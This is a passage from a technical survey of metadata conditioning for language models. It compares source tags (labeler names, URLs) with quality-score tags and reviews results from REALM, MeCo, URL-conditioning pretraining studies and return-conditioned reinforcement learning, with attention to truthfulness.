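When the researchers used the GPT-3.5 template at test time, the same model's performance fell substantially, so it had learned to write differently under each tag. When they stated the source only once, at the start of the conversation, the student did much worse than with the source in every turn. They suggest that models tend to lose track of an early instruction as a conversation grows longer. Putting the tag before only the assistant's turns worked about as well as putting it before the user's turns too.

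OpenChat's tag names a source but works as a score with two levels. Wang and colleagues already knew that GPT-4 was better overall, so they gave it the higher reward and always prompted the model with GPT-4's tag. Unlike a score tag, this one doesn't depend on how good the individual answer is, so a mistake by GPT-4 gets the higher tag and a correct answer by GPT-3.5 gets the lower one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that grading by source may be too simple.

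Win rates also don't measure truth. GPT-4 was judging a model trained to write like GPT-4, and it may favor its own style. This bias can't fully explain OpenChat's win rates, because OpenChat also came first among open models of its size on one of the benchmarks when GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 were the judges. But those judges can also prefer a confident false answer. The closest thing to a test of truth was a set of multiple-choice exams, on which OpenChat scored 36.4% and Llama 2 scored 35.0% before fine-tuning. Three other fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored below 35.0%. Wang and colleagues report exam scores only for their finished model, so we don't know how much the tags contributed to its small gain.

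### A marker on useful data

In pretraining, a source tag can affect how much a model remembers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer, and measured how many bits a model stored per parameter. In one experiment, an eighth of the training text was useful and the rest was junk. The useful text described a limited group of people, and each of their facts appeared at least 100 times. The junk was biographies drawn from 100 million other people, who each appeared less than once on average.

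The table gives the capacity for useful facts as a fraction of what the same kind of model stored when the facts appeared 100 times with no junk. The marker was a special token at the start of each useful biography.

| Appearances of each useful fact | Junk in the data | Marker on useful data | Relative capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | None | No | 1 |
| 100 | 7/8 | No | 1/20 |
| 100 | 7/8 | Yes | 1/2 |
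| 300 | 7/8 | No | 1/3 |
| 300 | 7/8 | Yes | 1 |
| 1,000 | 7/8 | No | 1/1.3 |

At these ratios, a model that stored 100 million bits when trained without junk would store only 5 million with it, and 50 million if the useful data carried the marker. Marking every junk biography with a token reserved for junk also worked, but Allen-Zhu and Li consider that impractical because real junk comes from too many places to share one label.

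The model learned from training alone that the text after this marker repeats facts worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that putting the site's name before every web document should have the same effect, and no one would have to decide which sites are good. Other researchers have since tested website addresses in pretraining directly.

The result concerns memory, and "useful" here means repeated. The junk biographies were no less accurate than the useful ones, but each appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. When the junk instead repeated the same 1,000 people, it did no harm, even without a marker. A website that repeated one misconception in thousands of articles would count as useful in this sense, and a tag with its name could help the model memorise the misconception. The result does not show whether models also learn which source to believe.

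### REALM: using the source in training only

Ghiasvand and colleagues' method, REALM, uses labelers' identities without putting them in the text. The identity enters the training loss instead. If a question has K possible answers, the method assumes that

p(label | question, labeler i) = βᵢ × p(label | question) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

The p on the right is the student's own answer distribution, which does not depend on the labeler. The number βᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the labeler's expertise. In this model, the labeler gives the student's answer with probability βᵢ and otherwise guesses at random. Training adjusts the student and all the βs together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

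Differentiating the logarithm of this mixture shows how much each label changes the student. The change is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, multiplied by

βᵢ × p / (βᵢ × p + (1 − βᵢ) / K)

where p is the probability that the student currently gives to the label. Take a question with four options and a label to which the student gives 50%. The factor is 0.95 for a labeler with β = 0.9 and 0.18 for one with β = 0.1. If the student gives the label only 5%, the factors are 0.64 and 0.02. A weak labeler who contradicts the student therefore has almost no influence, while a strong one can still correct it.

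Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on four datasets with labels from real people. The table shows accuracy for a 250-million-parameter student model trained on one label per question.

| Dataset | Task | Plain fine-tuning (%) | REALM (%) | Trained on true labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiAttack | Is a comment a personal attack? | 84.7 | 92.4 | 96.3 |
| WikiToxicity | Is a comment toxic, neutral or healthy? | 63.7 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
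| SentPolarity | Is a sentence from a film review positive? | 84.2 | 87.0 | 90.8 |
| GoEmotions | Which emotion does a comment express? | 62.1 | 62.5 | 70.2 |

When the student was trained on several labels per question, REALM still beat the best of the alternatives, which included majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method, by 0.7 to 2.3 points on the first three datasets. GoEmotions was a control because its trained raters were all of similar quality, so the method had few differences to use. The other rater pools varied more in quality than a typical pool because the researchers built them from the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels.

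Similar caution applies to the simulated tests. In the hardest set-up, with one good labeler and two who were right only 10% of the time, REALM's average gain over plain fine-tuning with the largest student was 17.2 points. Much of this came from PIQA, which has only two options per question. The two bad labelers nearly always chose the wrong option on such questions, and plain fine-tuning taught the student to do the same. That student scored 26.3% on PIQA, well below chance, while the one trained with REALM scored 76.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 9.0 points.

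In another simulation, the labelers' errors were systematic. Each labeler's wrong answer was always a fixed number of places after the right one, with a different number for each labeler. By the rule as stated, on questions with two or three options, one labeler's shift would lead back to the right answer, so that labeler would never be wrong. RiddleSense avoids this problem because its questions have five options, and on it REALM gained 10.5 points with the largest student, compared with 10.1 when errors were random.

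This result is encouraging, but the training objective alone can't explain why the student learned the truth. Each of the two bad labelers followed a shifted pattern as consistently as the good one followed the truth, so the labels would have been just as probable if the student had learned one of the shifted patterns and given that labeler the high β. The student probably learned the truth because its earlier training made the right answers easier to learn than "two places after the right answer". But other false beliefs, such as that planets nearer the Sun are always hotter, may be as easy to learn as the truth.

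REALM's expertise values are useful in themselves, though they are better for ranking labelers than for estimating their accuracy. On the four benchmarks with more than two options, REALM gave labelers who were right 90% of the time values between 0.81 and 0.99, without seeing any true answers. It also ranked the labelers correctly on PIQA, but there it gave the good labeler only 0.28 in the hardest set-up.

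After training, the developer discards the values and asks the student a question with no tag. The developer doesn't need to know whom to trust at test time, but training has in effect already made that choice. If the student in the 100-question example could learn A's beliefs as easily as the truth, training would favor A's beliefs. When the student learns the truth, the best expertise values are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and the labels have an average log probability of −0.53. When it adopts A's answers throughout, those answers become perfectly predictable, so the best values are 1 for A and 0.3 for B, and the average rises to −0.32. Training would then treat B's correct answers about misconceptions as bad guesses, and the student would get 80 questions right.

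Part of the problem is that each labeler has a single expertise value. An extended version of REALM learns a separate value for each labeler on each task. In a simulation where each of three labelers was reliable on only one of three benchmarks, the largest student scored 61.4%, compared with 54.9% for plain fine-tuning and 64.8% for training on true labels. But the developer has to divide the questions into tasks beforehand, and a developer who could put all the popular misconceptions into a separate task would already know where the labelers go wrong. Even with that separate task, A's perfectly consistent wrong answers would fit the objective better than B's mostly right ones.

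REALM also requires a fixed list of possible answers, so it can't train a student on free-form replies, and its largest student had only 780 million parameters. Source tags can be used with free-form replies and larger models. They also let a user who discovers A's misconceptions after training switch to B's tag, whereas a developer who used REALM would have to retrain the student.

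## Training with the tag, and what direct comparisons of URLs and quality scores found

After tagging the data, the developer has to decide whether to train the student to predict the tags, how many examples to leave untagged, and whether to put the tag before or after the text. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from pretraining, where the tag is usually a web address (URL). The same research includes the most direct comparisons so far of source tags and score tags on the same data.

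### Whether to train on the tag itself

A language model can learn to predict every token of a training example, including the tag. Its loss then has two parts:

−log p(tag, text) = −log p(tag) − log p(text | tag)

The second part is conditional training. The first part teaches the student how common each tag is, which is of little use when the user supplies the tag. If 50 labelers contribute equally and answer random questions, the student's best prediction is a probability of 1/50 for each name, so this part of the loss never falls below log 50 = 3.9. Developers can remove the first part by masking the tag, so that the student still reads the tag but isn't trained to predict it.

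Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, masked the tag because training on it slightly lowered benchmark scores in their preliminary experiments. Korbak and colleagues trained on their good and bad tokens, and then had to stop their models from writing the bad token in the middle of a passage. A student that is never trained to predict tags is unlikely to write them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 196 billion parameters, describes using both approaches in turn. Its developers put each document's type, language, domain and source before the text, trained on those tags for about 3.8 trillion tokens, and then masked them.

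### Leaving the tag out of some examples

A model trained only on tagged text may work badly without a tag. Gao and colleagues measured this with 1.6-billion-parameter models trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. Their tag was the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org. They tested the models on ten benchmarks, with five solved examples before each question but no website name in the prompt.

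| Website names in training | Average accuracy without a tag (%) |
| --- | --- |
| On no documents | 55.7 |
| On all documents | 50.3 |
| On 90% of documents, mixed throughout training | 56.4 |
| On all documents for the first 90% of training, then on none | 56.7 |

Tagging every document lowered the score by 5.4 points, but leaving the tag off a tenth of the data turned that loss into a gain. Gao and colleagues chose to leave it off the final tenth, and called the method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". A cooldown of 20% worked as well as one of 10%, but one of 30% scored lower, at 56.2%.

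Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same 56.7%, so MeCo used a third less data. MeCo also beat ordinary training on documents selected by a quality classifier, which scored 56.0%. But the dataset's creators had already filtered it with the same classifier, so there was little left for it to remove. MeCo's gain was 0.2 points for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.6 points for models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. On two other web datasets, the 1.6-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 and 1.1 points.

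The 0.3-point lead of the cooldown over uniform mixing is too small to settle which is better. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate the role of chance, they ran the last 10% of ordinary training three times with different data, and the averages had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. But the three runs shared the first 90% of training, so complete runs would probably differ more. Uniform mixing also has a practical advantage, because a developer can stop training at any point and have a model that works without a tag, while a cooldown requires a final untagged stage first.

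When Gao and colleagues replaced every website name with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7%. The model therefore benefited from seeing which documents came from the same site, even without a name that could signal the site's reputation. Short topic descriptions written by another language model, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well (56.6%), but writing them took about as much computing time as training the model. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise documents from useful groups, or that the groups may only help it organise what it learns, without any judgment about quality.

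For a student trained on labelers' answers, the number of untagged examples should depend on how people will use the student. If users will always set a tag, the student doesn't need any. If some users will leave the tag out, untagged examples teach the student to answer without one, but it learns to answer as a blend of all the labelers. In the earlier example with 100 questions and two labelers, an ideal student used without a tag gets 80 questions right whether or not it also trained with tags.

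### Untagged prompts that are too short to reveal the source

Without a tag, a model has to guess the source from the prompt, so Castillo and colleagues worried that careless text in a prompt could lead to careless writing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that training with tags can make a model worse at guessing the source when the tag is missing.

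They trained small models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Each string began as a single symbol and grew in five steps, and at each step a rule replaced every symbol with two or three new ones. Each step had two possible sets of rules, which made 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. A tag showed which set was used for the first step, the first three steps or all five, and a random half of the training strings had no tag. At test time, the models received only the beginning of a string and had to complete it. The table shows the percentage of completed strings that followed the rules.

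| Steps described by the tag in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt | 50-symbol prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| 1 | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| 3 | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| 5 | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

When prompts had only five symbols, the models trained with detailed tags failed almost completely. With longer prompts they recovered, and those trained with one-step or three-step tags did slightly better than the untagged model. Higuchi and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which a tag makes it easier for the model to learn how each source continues a text, but gives it less practice at inferring the source without a tag. They also trained simple classifiers to read the grammar from the models' internal activations. After five symbols, these classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three-step or five-step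 tags. By 50 or 100 symbols, most of the gap had closed.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A model that can't identify the grammar should predict the next symbol worse, yet all the models had practically the same prediction loss. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the benefit and the harm cancel out on average. But the losses were also the same at the fifth symbol, where the harm should have been greatest. The test of completed strings may exaggerate small differences between the models, because one wrong symbol makes the whole string count as wrong.

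The problem only arises when the model is used without a tag. The tagged models' loss was much lower when the test strings had tags than when they didn't. Higuchi and colleagues advise against tagging in more detail than the model could infer from a typical prompt. That advice could be hard to follow when tagging by labeler, because if the developer assigns questions at random, even a long question contains no clue about who would have answered it.

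Solved examples in the prompt do contain clues about the labeler, but even correct examples can act as a tag for the wrong one. Suppose an ideal student has learned from the misinformed labeler A and the careless labeler B, and assumes all the answers in a prompt come from the same person. The prompt begins with five ordinary questions and their right answers. A would get all five right, while B would do so with a probability of only 0.75⁵ = 0.24, so the student puts 81% of its probability on A. Its chance of correctly answering a question about a misconception then falls from 0.375 to 0.14. If one of the five examples were a question about a misconception, answered correctly, the student could rule out A, and the chance would rise to 0.75.

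### The first direct comparison

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi compared URLs with quality scores on the same text in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (May 2025). They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of educational web pages. They tagged each page with its full URL for one model and with its quality score for another. The scores came from a classifier trained on more than 400,000 pages that Llama 3 had rated from 0 to 5 for educational value. A third tag described the page's topic and format, using 24 categories for each.

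They masked the tags and left them empty for a random 10% of documents throughout training. When a document was too long for one training sequence, they repeated its tag at the start of each piece. They tested every model on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language, including school science, common sense and university exam subjects. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Tag in training | No solved examples, no tag at test time | Five solved examples, no tag at test time | Five solved examples, tag set at test time |
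| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 | Not applicable |
| URL | 46.9 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| URL and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 | Not reported |

With five solved examples in the prompt, the model trained with URLs beat the untagged model on all nine benchmarks. It matched the untagged model's final average after only 60 billion tokens. Without solved examples it had almost no advantage, which fits the finding that models trained with URLs need a longer prompt to infer the source. Tagging with the quality score did not help, and adding the score to the URL removed the URL's gain. Fan and colleagues suggest that the two tags gave the model conflicting signals about how to group the documents.

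For the last column, they chose a URL by hand to suit each benchmark, such as a trivia site for science questions and a how-to site for practical ones. For the score, they always wrote "Quality Score: 5". Setting the tag added 0.5 points for the URL and 0.4 for the score, so most of the URL's lead over the score existed without it. The URL's gain was spread over several benchmarks, while nearly all of the score's net gain came from one test of common sense. On that test, the score-tagged model rose from 41.0% to 44.3%, still below the untagged model's 45.1%.

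Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's cooldown recipe and got 46.7%, no better than ordinary training and 1.1 points below uniform mixing. Gao and colleagues had found the cooldown slightly better than uniform mixing. Fan and colleagues mention differences in the data, models and testing software as possible reasons for the different results. Until the cause is known, a developer who needs a model to work both with and without tags would do well to try both recipes.

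### Finer quality scores

The score tag in this experiment had just three values (3, 4 and 5), because FineWeb-Edu contains only pages with a rounded score of 3 or more. That may be why a source tag seemed to help and a score tag didn't. In *Beyond URLs* (November 2025), Fan, Hashemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a finer scale. They multiplied the classifier's unrounded score by ten, giving whole numbers from 25 to 50. They also had a language model describe each page's topic and format in its own words instead of choosing from fixed categories.

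| Tag before the text | Average accuracy, no tag at test time (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46.7 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 |
| Five filler tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |
| Full URL | 47.7 |

The finer score closed more than half of the gap to the URL, and it too matched the untagged model's final result after 60 billion tokens. The score therefore failed in May largely because its scale was too coarse. Developers who round their ratings to a few values may be losing much of the benefit.

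The remaining lead of 0.4 points is hard to interpret. The result for each tag that beat the untagged model is an average of three training runs. But the untagged model's results probably come from a single run, because they are identical to those from May on every benchmark, so the size of each gain over it is uncertain.

The filler tokens raised the average by 0.4 points, even though they were the same five new tokens before 90% of the training sequences and so contained no information about any document. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention patterns on these tokens varied with a document's quality, and they suggest that the model used the tokens to store its own estimate of that quality. A pair of empty markers alone had no such effect. If extra tokens alone can produce a gain of 0.4 points, the information in the fine score may account for as little as 0.2 points, and the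 information in the URL for 0.6.

The model trained with both useful tags, the URL and the fine score, learned faster at first but ended about level with the untagged model. This may be partly because the tags carry overlapping information. When the researchers trained classifiers to read a document's quality from the models' internal activations, the classifiers did best on the models trained with URLs and those trained with fine scores, so models evidently learn something about quality from URLs. Overlap can explain why the second tag added nothing, but not why the first tag's gain disappeared.

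### Putting the tag after the text

If the tag comes after the text, the student learns p(tag | text) instead of p(text | tag), so the developer can't mask the tag, and the user can't set it before asking a question. With score tags, the student learns to predict scores. It could then write several answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score, though it would inherit the original scorer's quirks. With source tags, it learns to guess who wrote an answer, which doesn't show whether the answer is right.

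Fan and colleagues put the tag after the text to see whether predicting it would improve the model in general. The fine description of topic and format scored highest at 47.3%, while the coarse quality score reached 47.1% and the URL 46.8%. A model trained with the better of these tags needed about 80 billion tokens to match the untagged model, compared with 60 billion for the best tags before the text.

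Here the fine quality score reached 46.8%, worse than the coarse one. The model had learned to predict the fine scores very accurately, and Fan and colleagues suspect that it devoted too much of its capacity to that task. As evidence, they found that its early layers contained less information about a document's topic than those of the model trained on coarse scores. Putting a URL before the text and a coarse score after it worked no better than the URL alone.

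The tag has to come before the answer if the user wants to choose between labelers at test time. It can come before or after the question, because either way both the question and the tag are in the student's context when it starts to answer.

### What the URL tells the model

A URL can identify a page's subject as well as its source. In https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata, "en.wikipedia.org" names the website and "Metadata" gives the subject. Fan and colleagues trained models with each part separately.

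| Part of the URL in training | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| The opening "https://" | 46.6 |
| The website's name | 47.2 |
| The rest of the address | 46.9 |
| The full URL | 47.7 |

Tagging with only the website's name, the part of the URL that identifies a text's source, scored 47.2%, almost the same as the fine quality score's 47.3%. So the full URL's lead over the score may come from its description of the page, which neither a labeler's name nor a rating would provide. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the website's name worked about as well as the full URL (56.7% against 56.8%). Using only the ending, such as "org", lost about half of the gain, so a very coarse source tag seems to have the same weakness as a very coarse score.

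The end of a URL also makes training look more successful than it is, because it often contains words from the page's text that the model can copy. Models trained with only that part reduced training loss almost as fast as models trained with the full URL, but improved much less on benchmarks. A developer who compares tags by training loss alone would therefore favor any tag that reveals part of the text.

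The data put the score at a disadvantage in another way. Since the dataset's creators had removed every page that scored below 3, the tag had only the better pages to tell apart. SteerLM's ratings were also most useful when the answers varied widely in quality. A comparison on unfiltered web pages could favor the score, because it would then mark the pages that the filter had removed. (It could also favor the URL, which would mark the sites they came from.)

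Educational value also differs from truth. A page that presents a popular misconception as fact in clear textbook style may get a high score, while a correct but carelessly written forum post may get a low one. None of the nine benchmarks focuses on popular misconceptions, so a model could improve on all of them while repeating more false claims from its sources.

### Signs of an effect on truthfulness

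Gao and colleagues included TruthfulQA, the test of common false beliefs, among their ten benchmarks. The table compares ordinary training with MeCo, again without a tag at test time. The last three rows use the same dataset as the first.

| Model size and training data | Ordinary training (%) | MeCo (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 billion parameters, DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 1.6 billion parameters, RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
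| 1.6 billion parameters, C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 600 million parameters, DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 3 billion parameters, DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |

Website names raised the score on all three datasets at 1.6 billion parameters but lowered it at the other three sizes. The choice of the 817 questions alone gives each score a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance, though the 7.5-point gain on C4 probably isn't.

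The results during training are more suggestive. As ordinary training of the 1.6-billion-parameter model on DCLM continued, its average over all ten benchmarks rose from 48.7% to 55.7%, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1% to 35.2%, as one would expect if it were learning popular misconceptions along with everything else. MeCo's score also fell, but from 32 billion tokens onward it stayed 2 to 4 points higher. But these measurements all follow the same training process, so they aren't independent confirmations. A model with ordinary training on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8%, which removes most of MeCo's lead.

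If website names do help with truthfulness, this may be because the model ties a claim to the sites that make it instead of learning it as a general fact. *MAPLE* (2026) provides some support from news articles, where the right answer to a question such as "Who is the president?" can depend on the country. Including each article's origin in the training data gave a modest but consistent benefit over supplying it only at test time. The paper attributes most of the benefit to the URL, partly because it identifies the country and the news outlet. But for these questions the model only has to match the answer to the country. When two sources disagree about the temperature of Mercury, it also has to identify which source is more reliable.

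### No direct test with labelers

No published experiment appears to have compared labelers' names with quality scores as tags on the same fine-tuning answers. Ghiasvand and colleagues come close with REALM, but they don't put labelers' names in the text or compare their method with score tags. Gao and colleagues don't study how tags in pretraining interact with later training, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether tags can improve that later training.

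The results for websites are therefore an uncertain guide to tagging by labeler. A website's pages share a subject and a style, and a large site has thousands of them. Labelers who answer random questions in a fixed format may differ only in their errors, and each may have given only a few hundred answers. The student would then have to learn from the tags how the labelers' errors differ, which the web experiments did not isolate from subject and style.

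A direct test would need answers from identified labelers, ratings of those answers from a scorer who didn't see who wrote them, and verified questions about which some labelers hold false beliefs. The researchers would train one student with labelers' names, one with fine-grained scores, one with both and one with neither. They would also have to repeat the comparison with a scorer who shares the labelers' false beliefs, because the earlier calculations predict that the score tag does well with an independent scorer but badly with this one.

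## Setting a score tag at test time

The main practical advantage of a score tag over a source tag is that a user can set it to the highest score without knowing anything about the labelers or the question.

The top value can still be a poor choice. It may be so rare in the training data that the student never learned what it means. It may also mark answers that scored well by luck or for reasons unrelated to truth. Much of the relevant evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have trained models to act on a requested score since at least 2019.

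### Requests beyond the training data

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a language-model architecture on recorded games and simulated robot movements instead of text. Each record lists what the agent saw, what it did, and its return, the total reward still to come. The return acts as a score tag before every action, and the model learns to predict the action that follows. At test time, the user sets the desired return at the start and a program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target is 20 points and the agent wins 1, the tag becomes 19.

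The achieved returns rose and fell with the requested ones on every task, and matched them almost exactly on Pong and two simulated robots. On another game, Seaquest, the researchers could request a higher return than any recorded game had earned, and they concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

The main results on four Atari games suggest that such requests don't help much. The table compares the model with the same network trained without returns. A score of 0 matches random play, and 100 matches a professional player.

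| Game | Requested return, compared with the best in the data | Score with a requested return | Score without returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | About the same | 267.5 | 138.9 |
| Pong | About the same | 106.1 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | About 5 times as high | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Qbert | About 5 times as high | 15.4 | 17.3 |

The clear gains came on the two games where the requested return was close to the best return in the data. But four games are too few to show that the size of the request caused the gains, and scores varied widely between the three training runs for each game.

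*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance followed the requested return up to a point near the highest return in the data, then fell steeply. How badly a model failed beyond that point depended on data quality and the model's architecture.

When ratings only go up to 5, a user is unlikely to request a 7, but can still request a rating that never appeared in training for that kind of question. Suppose 5s are common overall, but no labeler has ever earned one on a difficult kind of question. The 5s in training then appear only with easy questions, so a student asked for a 5 on a hard question may answer in the short, confident style that suits easy ones.

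An ambitious request won't always make the student combine the best parts of different answers. Chen and colleagues did see something like this in a small puzzle. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points and asked it for short routes. Its routes were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them joined pieces of different walks. However, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give theoretical and experimental evidence that these models can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. They also construct a task in which the only useful requests are for returns that almost never occur. With 20 decisions in a row, learning to meet such a request would take on the order of 10 billion recorded attempts.

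### High scores that record luck

A score records how a choice turned out, including any luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a sure payment of 0.9 and a gamble that pays 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. In the training data, agents chose each option half the time. A student asked for a return of 1 will always gamble, because only gamblers ever received 1, and it will earn 0.1 on average. A student asked for 0.9 will take the sure payment.

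No request solves it when both options are gambles that pay either 1 or 0:

| | How often the recorded agents chose it | Chance of winning | Share of all records that chose it and won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good gamble | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Bad gamble | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Each gamble accounts for half of the wins, so a student asked for a return of 1 picks each gamble half the time and earns 0.5 on average. Always choosing the good gamble would earn 0.9. Asking for a return of 0, the only other possible request, earns even less than 0.5.

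Random errors by a scorer have the same effect. If 10% of labelers give the right answer and the scorer judges 90% of answers correctly, half of the answers with a high score are wrong. More data doesn't help, because the student has correctly learned which answers received high scores.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) independently reached the same conclusion. In its example, one action always pays 1, while another, a gamble, pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The recorded agents chose both equally often, so a third of those who received 1 had gambled. A student given a target score of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and earns an average of (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17. The paper points out that most standard tests, including Atari games, have little randomness and so hide this problem.

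The problem affects truthfulness directly when later events determine the score. Suppose labelers forecast an event that has a 70% chance of happening, and their score is

1 − (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An honest forecast of 70% scores 0.91 or 0.51, with an average of 0.79. A forecast of 100% scores 1 or 0, with an average of 0.70. The honest forecast is better on average but can never earn a perfect score, so a student asked for a perfect score will claim to be certain.

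Both analyses give conditions under which a requested score works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues need three:

1. The requested return has a probability of at least α in the data, from every starting point.
2. The result of an action is almost fixed, so that it differs from the usual result with a probability of at most ε.
3. The request falls by exactly the reward received after each step.

If each reward is between 0 and 1 and there are H steps, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

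ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

With no randomness at all, ε is 0 and an ideal student earns what the user asks for, provided the data contain it.

Under Paster and colleagues' condition, a student can reliably achieve the goal described by a tag only if knowing that someone achieved it reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. "Chose the good gamble" meets this condition, but "won the gamble" does not. Their method, ESPER, sorts the records into groups that reflect the agents' choices but not their luck, replaces each record's return with its group's average, and trains on the averages. In tests where the best possible average was 1, ESPER scored 1.00 on a gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048, compared with −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57 for ordinary return tags.

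Paster and colleagues compare these groups to datasets produced by different agents, which makes them similar to sources. A developer who knows who wrote each forecast could tag it with that labeler's average score instead of the forecast's own score. The honest forecaster's tag would be 0.79 and the overconfident one's 0.70, so asking for the higher value would select honest forecasts. But an average may not show where a labeler goes wrong. In the earlier example with 100 questions, asking for the higher value would select the misinformed labeler A over the careless labeler B.

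### The scorer's quirk at the top of the scale

If a score is simply the sum of quality, a labeler's quirk, and noise, asking the model for a higher score increases the quirk in proportion to quality. Real scales can be worse, because text may need the quirk to get a top score.

Suppose a scorer gives plainly written answers a 4 if they are right and a 2 if they are wrong, but gives every confident-sounding answer a 5. Of 100 answers, 40 are plain and right, 20 are plain and wrong, 20 are confident and right, and 20 are confident and wrong.

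| Requested rating | Right answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60% |
| 2 | 0% |
| 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 50% |

Asking for a 5 works worse here than using no tag, even though the ratings are informative and 5s are common. The developer can't tell this from the ratings, and needs questions with known answers to discover that asking for a 4 works better.

### Setting several attributes together

With several attributes, the user has to choose a combination of scores, and many combinations rarely occur in the training data. HelpSteer2's 21,362 rated answers are spread unevenly, and an even spread would still provide fewer than seven examples of each possible combination.

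At test time, HelpSteer set every attribute to 4, the maximum. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues kept helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 but lowered complexity and verbosity to 2. They had found this gave better answers than setting both to 4, which they attribute to the longer and more complex answers in the new dataset.

The average ratings help to explain the choice. The last two columns show how many standard deviations each request lies above the average.

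| Attribute | Average rating | Requested value | Distance of the requested value | Distance of a 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 2 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 2 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

The requested score for every attribute is within one standard deviation of the average, while the maximum would have been far outside the usual range for two of them. These distances are only a rough guide to the student's training data, because the student trained on other answers, tagged by a scorer that had learned from these ratings. Rarity can't be the whole explanation for the choice, because the researchers still requested a 4 for complexity or verbosity with the first HelpSteer dataset, where that score was about as extreme.

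Wang and colleagues also used only this one combination when they refined the model with SteerLM 2.0. They say that in theory the method calls for sampling many combinations. A user who requests a different combination therefore relies mostly on the original SteerLM training.

A developer can avoid choosing a combination by merging the ratings into one score before training. For other training methods in the same work, the researchers used

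0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

These weights were chosen because they best separated good answers from bad ones on a public test of reward models. Complexity and verbosity have no weight. If a student were trained with this score as its tag, its user would have only one value to set but could no longer control length and correctness separately.

### Asking for a high but common value

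The simplest precaution is to choose a value that the student has seen often:

1. Count how often each tag value occurs in the training data, separately for each kind of question if possible.
2. Discard values that are too rare to learn from.
3. Ask for the highest value that remains.

When scores contain random errors, Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on how far the result can fall short of the request gets looser as the requested score gets rarer. An answer to a single question is one step, so H = 1. If the scorer's rating differs from its usual rating 5% of the time, and half of the answers to a question have the requested rating, the shortfall is at most 0.05 × (2 + 2) = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only 5% of the answers have that rating, the limit is 0.05 × (20 + 2) = 1.1, which is more than the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. Both figures are worst cases, but a high rating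 is more likely to be a scorer's mistake when high ratings are rare.

Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution. They usually requested an expert's return, but for one robot, HalfCheetah, they requested half of that because its recorded returns were relatively low and the smaller request worked better.

One fixed value may still be too high for hard questions and needlessly low for easy ones. A developer can address this by changing either what the tag records or how the user sets it.

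### Tagging by advantage

An action's advantage is how much better its expected result is than the average for the same situation:

advantage = expected score after this action − expected score before choosing

An advantage tag usually needs only two values, positive and negative, and the user always asks for positive. The tag compares an answer with other answers to the same question, so the better answers to a hard question get the positive tag even if their absolute scores are low. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used advantage-conditioned policies for its robots in November 2025.

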